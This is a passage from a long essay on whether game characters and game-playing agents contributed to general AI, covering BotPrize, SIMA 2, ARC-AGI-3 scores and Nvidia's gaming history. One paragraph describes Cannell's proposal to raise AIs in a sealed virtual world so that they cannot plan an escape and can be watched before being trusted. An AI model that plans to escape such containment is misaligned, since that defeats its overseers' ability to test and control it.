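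Miikkulainen said that reaching 50% had taken five years and was not a fluke. He expected the methods to be useful for games, training simulations and robots that get on better with people. They may be, but those uses would be progress in believability. The BotPrize shows that a bot can be as believable as a human, at least by the judges' standards, and still have very little general ability.

### Would conversation be harder to fake?

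A defender of the incremental path can fairly reply that a shooter tests too little. The judges watched figures run, jump and shoot, but could not ask them anything. Alan Turing's original 1950 test was a typed conversation in which the judge could bring up any subject. A bot can imitate a grudge by continuing to chase someone, but it needs to know much more to explain the grudge.

Orkin's experience supports this reply. The dialogue in *F.E.A.R.* was separate from the planner, and programmers had to insert the lines into the code by hand. They needed a lot of trial and error to avoid mistakes such as a soldier asking for a status report from a comrade who had just lost all his limbs. Orkin thought that a game with ten times as much dialogue would need a system that chose lines using the same knowledge that guided the characters' other actions.

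At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he and his colleagues were trying to treat speech as part of a plan. A character might shout a warning about a grenade, for example, expecting an ally to move away from it. They also built a small role-playing prototype with three ways for the player to open a locked door. If the player asked for help without saying with what, the character guessed from the player's recent actions. A player who had collected gold and gone to a forge was probably making a key, and would need somebody to light the fire.

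This is much closer to the abilities that Laird and van Lent wanted. It gives researchers a good reason to work on conversation, but studios don't have to sell it. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* sounded intelligent because they talked only to each other and the player couldn't join in.

Even a character that does talk may need to know only about its job. Orkin also worked on *The Restaurant Game* with Deb Roy, the researcher who had worried that people would tire of training Novamente's pets. IEEE Spectrum reported that the two were using more than 10,000 sessions of human play to teach bots to speak and act believably in a restaurant. Such a bot could learn a lot about how people order lunch, but it would have no examples of how to respond to a customer who asked for help with a tax return.

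## Does skill at games grow into general ability?

A restaurant bot that knows nothing outside the restaurant does not meet the fourth of the five conditions, that improvements add up to general ability. Commercial characters provide little evidence about this condition, because studios had few reasons to make them broader. Game-playing agents, programs that AI laboratories train to play games, provide much better evidence.

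An agent takes the player's place, while a character is part of the game. SIMA 2, for example, is an agent that controls a game with key presses and mouse movements, and its makers want it to succeed at as many tasks as possible. A character may have to lose on purpose. An agent's success is therefore only indirect evidence about whether ever smarter characters could have led to general AI. But laboratories have given agents far more computing power and research than any studio gave a character, so if skill at games does grow into general ability, agents are more likely to show it.

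### Scoring intelligence across many games

AI researchers used to argue that serious progress in chess would produce techniques for solving real-world problems. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, answered "well, no". They wanted a measure that rewards breadth, and started from a definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formula is:

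Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, including its rules for giving rewards.
- V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
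- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment in the test.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose a test has only three games, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Three agents take it:

| Game | K | Weight | Copying specialist | Shop specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a signal | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Escape a maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
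| Run a shop | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.250** | **0.031** | **0.244** |

The formula is designed to reward breadth, and the all-rounder scores nearly eight times as much as the shop specialist even though it is worse at running a shop. But the copying specialist narrowly beats the all-rounder, because the simplest game has more than half of the total weight. A longer list of games would weaken this effect, but the choice of games and weights would still influence which agent was rated more intelligent.

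The formula also has two practical problems. No program can calculate K for every environment, and the formula ignores how long an agent takes to think, so an agent that needs a million years per move could get a perfect score. Schaul and colleagues proposed a version that people could actually use:

1. Write each game in a standard description language. Its complexity is then the length of that description plus the logarithm of the time the game takes to run. If the logarithm is to base 2, a game that takes twice as long to run has half the weight.
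2. Give the agent a fixed amount of time for each game. It can practise for as much of that time as it likes, then switch to an evaluation phase, and only the evaluation counts. The agent chooses when to switch, so it gains nothing by playing badly at first to make its improvement look bigger.
3. Pick games at random, with simpler ones more likely to come up, and average the agent's results. The estimate becomes more accurate with each game.

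Researchers chose games partly because the industry had produced many well-tuned environments as a side effect of competition. The games market's role in AI progress is therefore to supply tests.

Most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum are games that nobody would make or enjoy. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes using all the games that people might design for each other instead, and weighting each by how likely people are to create and spread it. An agent's score would depend on how well it learned a sample of these games compared with a typical person who had played for the same time. This measure is less universal, but closer to what people mean by general AI, because human games reflect human abilities.

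### Unseen games and virtual upbringings

Another weakness of a fixed set of games is that researchers can prepare for it. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) describes a car-racing competition in which early entrants evolved neural networks to keep the car on the track. Later entrants did better by writing simple steering rules by hand and using learning only to memorise the shape of the track. The cars got faster every year, but much of the improvement came from their designers.

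Togelius's solution was to test agents on games that the agents' designers had never seen. In the General Video Game AI competition, each entrant submitted a program to a server, which ran it on ten unfamiliar games in the style of 1980s arcade games. Entrants could practice on about 60 other games. He wanted software to eventually generate new games, because each secret set became practice material for the next contest. He considered general game playing of this sort the ideal test for general AI.

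Tree search, which tries many sequences of moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, did well in the competition. It can play an unfamiliar game without training, but only if it can run the copy much faster than the real game. Few commercial games allow this, and an agent can't fast-forward the real world. Even a good result on unseen games can therefore depend on a fast copy that an agent wouldn't have elsewhere.

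Togelius focused mostly on testing general intelligence, but Jacob Cannell argued that a game-like world might also be a place to develop it. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a 2010 LessWrong post, he proposed raising a community of AIs in a sealed virtual world, where they would believe they were human. He suggested this mainly for safety, since an AI that knows nothing of the outside world can't plan to escape into it, and its makers can watch how it treats others before they trust it.

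The argument implies that a multiplayer game might be a rich enough world for a general mind to develop in. People grew up to be generally intelligent in farming villages, without laboratories or libraries. If they needed only companions, language and problems to solve together, a simulation could provide these without accurate chemistry. Steve Grand had doubted that Second Life was rich enough for this. Cannell's proposal also needs a learning system as capable as a child's brain, since a dog that grows up in the same village doesn't learn to talk.

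### Champions at one game

For most of the 2010s, the best-known agents were specialists. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but it trained separately for each. Scientific American notes that it would be completely lost in a game it had not learned.

DeepMind's Atari agent, published in 2015, learned 49 games from the screen's pixels and the score. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a reward, and reached more than three quarters of a professional game tester's score on 29 of the games. The same design and learning method worked for boxing and pinball without anyone adjusting them. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play, so skill at pinball did not carry over to boxing.

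AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, reached the top league of *StarCraft II* in 2019, placing above 99.8% of ranked players. It began by imitating recordings of human matches, then trained for 44 days against many versions of itself. It could beat people it had never played before, who used their own strategies. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the game's three races, and none of them could play any other game.

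OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2* the same year, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game in ten months. It played a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, who have very different abilities. The bot kept much of its skill when OpenAI changed the network or the game's publisher changed the rules, but it needed a lot more training to learn more heroes. As with the Atari agent, a general method had produced a narrow player. OpenAI also used the same training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block.

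In 2021, DeepMind tried to produce broader agents by varying the games. It generated about 700,000 games in 4,000 simulated worlds, which it called XLand. One game might reward an agent for putting a purple pyramid next to a yellow sphere, while another player tried to keep them apart. The trained agents could make some progress on nearly all the games that DeepMind had held back from training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When they had no ready strategy, they often moved objects around until something worked.

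This was real transfer, and it supports the idea that variety makes an agent more general. But every game in XLand had the same physics, the same few kinds of objects and the same actions, so an XLand agent could not have started playing *StarCraft II*, let alone run a shop. The result doesn't refute Cannell either, because XLand had no language or society for an agent to grow up in.

### Agents that play commercial games

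Agents from 2025 and 2026 can move between commercial games, and most of them started as models already trained on text and pictures. The clearest example is the agent in *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The developers began with Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles both images and text. They trained it on 1,731 hours of people playing *Genshin Impact*, a large fantasy adventure, then on 200 hours of examples with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. Lumine finished the first act of the story in 56 minutes. New players took 78 minutes on average, and experts took 53.

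The developers then tried Lumine on other games without further training. In *Wuthering Waves*, which has similar controls and combat, it completed the first two missions in 107 minutes, compared with 101 for new human players. In *Honkai: Star Rail*, where characters take turns to fight, it took 7 hours to finish a chapter that took people 4.7 hours. The human averages come from only five people, some of whom stopped to read the story, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But completing hours of an unfamiliar game is much more than AlphaStar could have done.

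Lumine's mistakes in other games show that it was partly still playing as if it were in *Genshin Impact*. It called characters in *Wuthering Waves* by the names of *Genshin* characters. In *Star Rail*, it kept trying to jump across gaps, although that game has no jump. It also didn't understand how to choose a target in combat there, and got through some fights by happening to press the right keys. The more realistic *Black Myth: Wukong* hides the health display while the player explores, so Lumine mistook exploration for a film sequence and stood still, waiting for it to end. It could not complete the longer tasks.

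Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on a more varied set of seven commercial games and three research environments. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the laboratory started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of its general model Gemini, and trained it on recordings of human play paired with instructions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the training games and came close to experienced human players.

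Google DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had kept out of this training, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in each, and succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of *Minecraft* task. People who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks and 19% of *Minecraft* tasks at their first attempt. The SIMA team thought its agent was approaching this level, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to search in the wrong places. People also learned so fast that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks.

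ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used far more games. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent built from a vision-language model and trained on more than 20,000 hours of play across over 500 games. The agent did better than new human players in two of four unfamiliar browser games, and beat general models such as GPT-5 on most maps in a version of the shooter *Doom*. The browser games paused while the agent was thinking, an advantage people don't get. For each game, the researchers also compared the agent's best score from at least five runs with the best score from a group of at least four people, which shows little about how reliably either played.

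The most useful result in *Game-TARS* for the fourth condition is that training on other games raised the agent's success in *Minecraft* from 42% to 65%. The incremental path needs skills to carry over and accumulate in this way, but the training used data from hundreds of games made by competing studios. A studio improving the shopkeeper in its own series would not normally have that data.

Agents can also learn to play without a language model. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of video that showed the player's controller on screen, drawn from more than 1,000 games. A system worked out which buttons people had pressed, and the agent learned to predict the next presses from a single picture. The agent's vision component had learned from captioned images, but the agent received no instructions in words.

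To test transfer, Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on other games, then on a limited amount of play from a game they had left out. They compared it with an agent of the same design that had not been trained on the other games. Training on the other games improved the success rate by 10% on average across different amounts of data, and by up to 52% on one type of task when data was scarce. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise a success rate of 50% to 55%. Training on a thousand games helped NitroGen learn a new one, but it was still far from being able to play any new game well.

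### Do new games still defeat AI?

Togelius returned to the subject in 2026 with a paper arguing that AI remained poor at unfamiliar games. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, he and his colleagues found a different fault in each of the main methods. Reinforcement learning fits agents so closely to their training that changing the colours on the screen can ruin their play. Tree search needs a fast simulation of the game. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games but have little training in choosing actions and seeing the results. When they do well, it is often because people have built special tools for that game.

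The paper's boldest claim is that a language model facing a game it has not seen will meet "almost certain failure", as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. As an alternative to existing tests, Togelius and colleagues proposed that an AI should be able to win any of the top 100 games on Steam, a large online games shop, or in Apple's App Store, without having trained on them and in about the same playing time as a person. They wrote that researchers were "nowhere near" this and were not seriously attempting it.

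They also compared learning times. An agent using curiosity-based reinforcement learning might need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually work out a new game's mechanics in under ten. Finishing a game is different from working out its mechanics, so the comparison understates or overstates the gap depending on the game. The 45,000 years that OpenAI Five needed better illustrate how inefficient such learning can be.

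Togelius had direct evidence that language models played games poorly. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) adapted the games from his earlier competition and ran GPT-4o-mini on all 118, with up to five levels each. The model failed most levels, including small ones that people find simple. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of the models he had tested on the updated benchmark, "They absolutely suck. All of them." But GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since.

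### ARC-AGI-3

The best check on the 2026 paper is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games are turn-based, use abstract shapes and come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal. This makes it hard to succeed by remembering facts. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the highest score among leading models at launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

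The score compares the number of actions that the model takes with a human baseline, which is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. For each level, the formula is:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, not 10%. Later levels count for more. The ARC Prize team planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the person, and even a level completed at that limit would earn 4%. So the scores below 1% mean the models were failing nearly everything, not just playing slowly.

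At that point, Togelius and colleagues were right about this kind of game. Researchers at Duke University also found an example of the special tools that the paper criticised. They used a harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With a harness that people had designed for one familiar environment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in that environment but zero in an unfamiliar one.

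Scores then rose within months. GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Opus 4.8 got 1.5%, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, who pointed out that extending the trend would have models solving the whole benchmark by the end of the year. The later results were:

| Model | Official harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
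| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that the company turned on for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material when the conversation became too long. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. It described the gain as a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures probably don't come from exactly the same test.

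ARC Prize ran both tests of GPT-6 Astra on games that were not fully public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* adds that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions than people on average.

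Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the headline score depended on OpenAI's setup, and noted that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after the launch. The setup matters, but the title overstates this, since Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard harness, which let it carry only its own notes forward. The scoring formula squares efficiency, so a model that used about 26% more actions than the human baseline on every level would get that score.

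In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. Unlike the harness in the Duke test, one that keeps a model's own reasoning doesn't give it information about how to play. It lets the model keep its thoughts between moves, as people do.

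Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so Anthropic could have trained it on games of the same type, though nobody has shown that it did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later still.

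In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the harness that keeps its reasoning. The team Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a solution that anyone can download and run offline. The progress therefore probably does not depend on one company's setup.

These results contradict the claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a new game. The best models can now explore an unfamiliar puzzle game, discover its goal and finish it more efficiently than most people. Togelius and colleagues' test of the top 100 games is still much harder. Those games may last dozens of hours and require quick reactions in three dimensions, and Lumine had trouble with a health display that disappeared. ARC Prize says that solving ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove a model is general AI, because the games are small, closed environments.

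### What games added to the models

The newest agents are far more general than AlphaStar, but their generality didn't necessarily grow out of skill at games. Google DeepMind's tests of SIMA 2 help show which abilities came from games and which came from elsewhere. Without any game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Knowledge from text and pictures was therefore not enough to control a character, and Gemini gained something important it had lacked by training on games.

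But much of SIMA 2's breadth came from Gemini. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French and Mandarin, though its game training was all in English. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one. It could also practise new tasks in *ASKA* by itself, but a separate Gemini model suggested the tasks and graded the attempts. The earlier SIMA, which had learned its language only from descriptions of play, could do none of this. *Game-TARS* offers similar evidence, since adding pictures, text and tasks such as programming to the training raised success in *Minecraft* from 65% to 72%.

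The SIMA team also measured how game training affected Gemini's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The team considered these losses modest, and they are small for a model that had to learn such a different job. Still, if skill at games naturally grew into general ability, we would expect at least some of these scores to rise.

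A person who picks up a new game also relies on knowledge from outside games. Popular Science quotes Togelius and colleagues as saying that designers tailor good games to human intuition and common sense, so a new player already expects a key to open a door. So it would be unfair to criticise SIMA 2 for using what Gemini had learned from the internet. But this reliance on outside knowledge makes it less likely that games alone could have taught an agent everything it needed, at least with the methods that laboratories have tried.

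Future agents might learn more from games than SIMA 2 did. Researchers have not yet trained one in a world as rich as Cannell imagined, and laboratories may already be using puzzle games to teach their models to explore and plan. But a laboratory would choose games for what they teach, while a studio has to choose improvements that players will buy. A studio that wanted its shopkeeper character to help with a tax return would do better to give it a language model than to train it further in haggling.

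## What did the games business contribute to today's general AI?

A game studio that wanted to give a shopkeeper character a language model would probably rent one from a company outside the games business. The leading general models of 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of these models began as a game character, though games contributed to their development.

### Where the general models came from

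The technical history starts with translation. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly by translating English into German and French. A transformer learns which other words matter for interpreting each word in a passage. In 2018, OpenAI trained one to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books, and found that it then needed little further training to answer questions or classify sentences. OpenAI kept adding text and computing power, which led to GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

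OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation to build general AI safely, funded by donations from wealthy people in technology. By 2019, it needed more computing power than donations could buy, so it set up a company that could take investment. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023. Google could pay for its models with money from search advertising. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised money from investors including Google and Amazon, and sells subscriptions and access to its models.

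Entertainment has not been an important customer for OpenAI either. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman why the company had dropped video generation. Brockman replied that it had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and would not have enough computing power even for those. He mentioned entertainment among the many other uses. He also thought the company had settled the debate about how far text models could go, saying "it is going to go to AGI".

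By September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman thought they had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Whether or not Astra deserves the label, it can work out an unfamiliar puzzle game more efficiently than most people, and it descends from the model trained on 7,000 books.

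Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, comes closest to being an exception. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped to invent the transformer. The company trained its own language models and let people chat with invented characters for fun, and its founders hoped to reach general AI. This was close to the incremental path, with conversation in place of a game. In 2024, Google hired Shazeer back to help lead work on its Gemini models and paid to license the company's technology. Character.AI switched to models built by other companies, and its new chief executive said in 2025 that it had given up on building general AI. Its characters still had plenty of users, but it was cheaper to use another company's model. This shows how the fifth condition, that no other route arrives first, would fail in practice.

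Games contributed to the methods for training language models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, asked which was better, and turned the answers into rewards. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, and the researchers also tried the method on Atari games. The same year, OpenAI published a general method for reinforcement learning, also tested on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later combined the two methods to train InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. This is good evidence for claim (c), that games are a useful place to train and test AI. But the researchers used games from around 1980, and their work didn't depend on whether those games still sold.

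### The arithmetic of pixels

The largest contribution from games was hardware. A 3D game stores a scene as the coordinates of a great many points, and when the player turns round, the computer has to rotate them all. In two dimensions, a turn of about 37 degrees looks like this:

new x = 0.8x − 0.6y

new y = 0.6x + 0.8y

A point at (5, 10) therefore moves to (−2, 11). Suppose that 5 and 10 are signals reaching two artificial neurons, and that 0.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 are the strengths of the connections. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its connection strengths and adds the results, so the two neurons also get −2 and 11. A common type of neuron then replaces negative numbers with zero, which would make the outputs 0 and 11.

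In the game, the four numbers depend on where the player is looking. In a neural network, training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors, and calculating the adjustments takes more multiplication and addition.

Both jobs also divide easily into parts that can be done at the same time. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that changes 60 times a second needs about 124 million pixel colours every second, and the computer can usually work out one pixel without waiting for the next. The same is true of neurons in one layer of a network. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has hundreds or thousands of small processors that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, which suit work where each step depends on the last, such as applying the castle guard's rules for patrolling and chasing. So game characters ran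 mostly on the ordinary processor, not on the GPU that later proved so useful for AI.

Researchers moved AI onto graphics cards, whereas Laird and van Lent had expected new cards to help AI by taking other work off the main processor.

### Two gaming cards and a photograph contest

Huang and two colleagues founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for games. Prospect's *How video games wrote the future* (2025), which draws on Stephen Witt's biography of Huang, describes an important decision in 1998. John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom* and *Quake*, wanted more speed for *Quake III*, so Huang had a card made for him that split the work into small pieces and processed them at the same time. Most of the industry then considered this approach, called parallel computing, a dead end. In 2007, Nvidia released Cuda, software that let programmers use its graphics cards for other calculations.

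The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton tried Cuda and suggested that two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, use it for recognising images. They built AlexNet, a neural network with about 60 million adjustable numbers, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which were sold to PC gamers for about $500 each. The network was too large for one card's memory, so they split it between the two. Training took five or six days.

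In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program could make five guesses about what each photograph showed. AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics cards, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Other researchers quickly adopted the same approach. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, later co-founded OpenAI.

Nvidia's business changed more slowly, and then very fast:

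| Period | Nvidia's revenue | Share from gaming | Share from data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2016 | $5.0 billion | 56% | 7% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 8% | 90% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 7% at most | 93% |

In one quarter of 2025, NVIDIA's revenue was $51.2 billion from data centres and $4.3 billion from gaming, the latter according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. A year later, its quarterly data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than 300 times what it earned from data centres in the whole year to January 2016. The largest cloud companies alone accounted for $60.1 billion of that quarter's revenue. NVIDIA now groups gaming with everything else outside data centres as "Edge Computing", which brought in $8.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion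 as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so gaming made up at most about 7% of the total.

The research firm Newzoo estimates that players worldwide spent a little under $200 billion on games in 2025. At its current rate, Nvidia's data centre business takes in more than twice that a year. Game sales could not have paid for AI on this scale, even if studios had spent every dollar on it. A slower route to general AI could have been cheaper, so they might not have needed to. Gaming made its contribution earlier, by supporting Nvidia for two decades before AI became this expensive.

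Huang told Fortune in 2017 that "Video games was our killer app", because games needed a huge amount of computing and sold in huge numbers. He meant that players' money had paid for better chips. Laird and van Lent had used nearly the same phrase in 2000, but they meant that games would give people a reason to build human-level AI.

### Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the best example of someone who went from games to general AI. At 15, he entered a magazine competition for a job at the studio Bullfrog. His entry, *Chess Invaders*, came third, but he got work there anyway. At 17, he designed *Theme Park* with Peter Molyneux. The game sold over a million copies, according to Time Extension's *The Co-Creator Of Theme Park Just Won The Nobel Prize* (2024). The player builds rides and food stands, and simulated visitors get hungry, grow bored or start fights with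 the staff.

After university, Hassabis worked briefly at Lionhead on *Black & White*, then founded his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. Because he owned the studio and cared about AI, he had about as good a chance as anyone to pursue smarter characters through the market. Elixir's first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was a serious attempt at richer characters. The studio had promised an eastern European country with up to a million simulated citizens, but the game it released in 2003 was much smaller. Elixir closed in 2005. Hassabis left the industry, took a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

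He told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that he thought of himself as an engineer when he was programming AI for games, and now thinks of himself as a scientist first. His interest in AI also seems to predate his games career. PC Gamer's *Black and White's AI programmer just won a Nobel prize* quotes him as saying that learning about chess computers got him thinking about how they played.

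DeepMind began with games, but used them as tests. In a lecture in March 2025, Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground for AI systems", and he has said elsewhere that the ultimate aim was general-purpose algorithms. Games have clear goals, and an AI's results can be compared with those of human players. An early version of DeepMind's Atari agent, published in 2013, beat a human expert at three of seven games. Within months, Google bought the company for about £400 million, in large part because of that result, according to Prospect.

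The Atari result also brought games closest to raising money for general AI directly, but the money came from Google, a search company that was impressed by the research. Before that, DeepMind had relied on investors such as Elon Musk. Hassabis's history therefore strongly supports claim (c). It gives some support to (b), the claim that the games business paid for the research, only if training a future founder counts as paying.

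### John Carmack

Carmack moved to AI much later, after making games, rockets and virtual reality headsets. He announced in 2019 that he would work on general AI, and founded Keen Technologies in 2022. The first $20 million came from technology investors and executives. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) lists no game studio among those who led the round. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, joined him in 2023. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, Carmack put the chance of initial success in general AI by 2030 at 60%.

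Keen Technologies had only six researchers in 2025, including Carmack and Sutton, and it deliberately avoided language models. Its slides from that year, *Research Directions*, say that these models "can know everything without learning anything". Carmack wanted an agent that would learn from its own experience. He listed several missteps, including working at too low a level, putting off larger experiments and starting with Sega Master System games. The group settled on Atari games, which have a long research history.

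Keen then asked whether a robot could learn those games in real time. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that costs less than $1,000. It uses a camera to film a small screen and motors to move an ordinary Atari joystick. In most research, the game pauses while the agent chooses a move, but here it keeps running. Even without counting the time the program takes to choose a move, the equipment takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, which is similar to a person's reaction time.

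The robot improved at all six games Javed and colleagues tried, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, in five and a half hours each. But when the group transferred what it had learned to another robot with the same design, the second robot played worse at every game. In *Pong*, it moved the paddle the right way but kept just missing the ball. The group let it continue learning on two of the games, and it improved at both.

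This is careful work on a real problem, but it is very far from general AI. According to the slides, agents should also do better at a new game after years of practice at others, but training on earlier games can even make them worse. Carmack's group identified the fourth of the five conditions, that improvements add up to general ability, as an unsolved research problem.

In July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton considers current deep learning methods weak and inefficient. He may be right, and a group this small is a poor test of the approach. So far, though, Carmack has probably contributed more to general AI through his demand for a faster graphics card for *Quake III*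 than through his work at Keen.

### Players' clips as training data

Games also supply data. Players upload clips of their games to a service called Medal. In 2025, Medal spun out General Intuition, a company that trains agents on these clips and has raised over $650 million. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, reports that Medal is on track to receive three billion videos a year.

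Many of these clips come with a record of what the player pressed, so a clip of somebody turning a corner, unlike an ordinary video, includes the action that caused the turn. General Intuition therefore avoids the trouble NitroGen's developers had reading buttons off the screen. Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, says in PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026) that people play games and operate robots remotely in the same way, by looking at a picture and moving a controller. He expects models that learn from games to work in the real world.

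In a LinkedIn post that Takahashi quotes, he also wrote that players have more simulated accidents in a day than happen across the United States. This is a sensible use of games, because a company can't crash thousands of real cars to teach a model about crashes. But a car in a racing game skids according to rules that somebody wrote to make the game fun. The Physical Atari robots lost some skill when they moved between two nearly identical bodies, and the step from a racing game to a road is much larger. The robots also show a possible solution, which is to keep learning after the move.

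*General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI bid $500 million for the data and that the company refused. If General Intuition succeeds, players will have taught a general agent for free, as Goertzel hoped they would teach his parrots. But they will have done it by playing with each other and sharing the results, which does not require the characters in their games to improve.

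### The 2010 forecast

General Intuition's funding comes mainly from investment firms such as Khosla Ventures and General Catalyst. This matters for the 2010 LessWrong forecast about general AI research, *The gaming industry is going to be a major source of funding*. The forecaster counted funding as "major" if it was enough to give good odds of progress, so the forecast could still be right even though cloud companies have spent far more.

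Several cases might count:

- **Tencent**, the Chinese company that earns more from games than any other company, has built its own language models, called Hunyuan, and invested in several AI laboratories. Games bring in roughly 30% of its revenue, and the rest comes from social media, advertising, payments and cloud computing.
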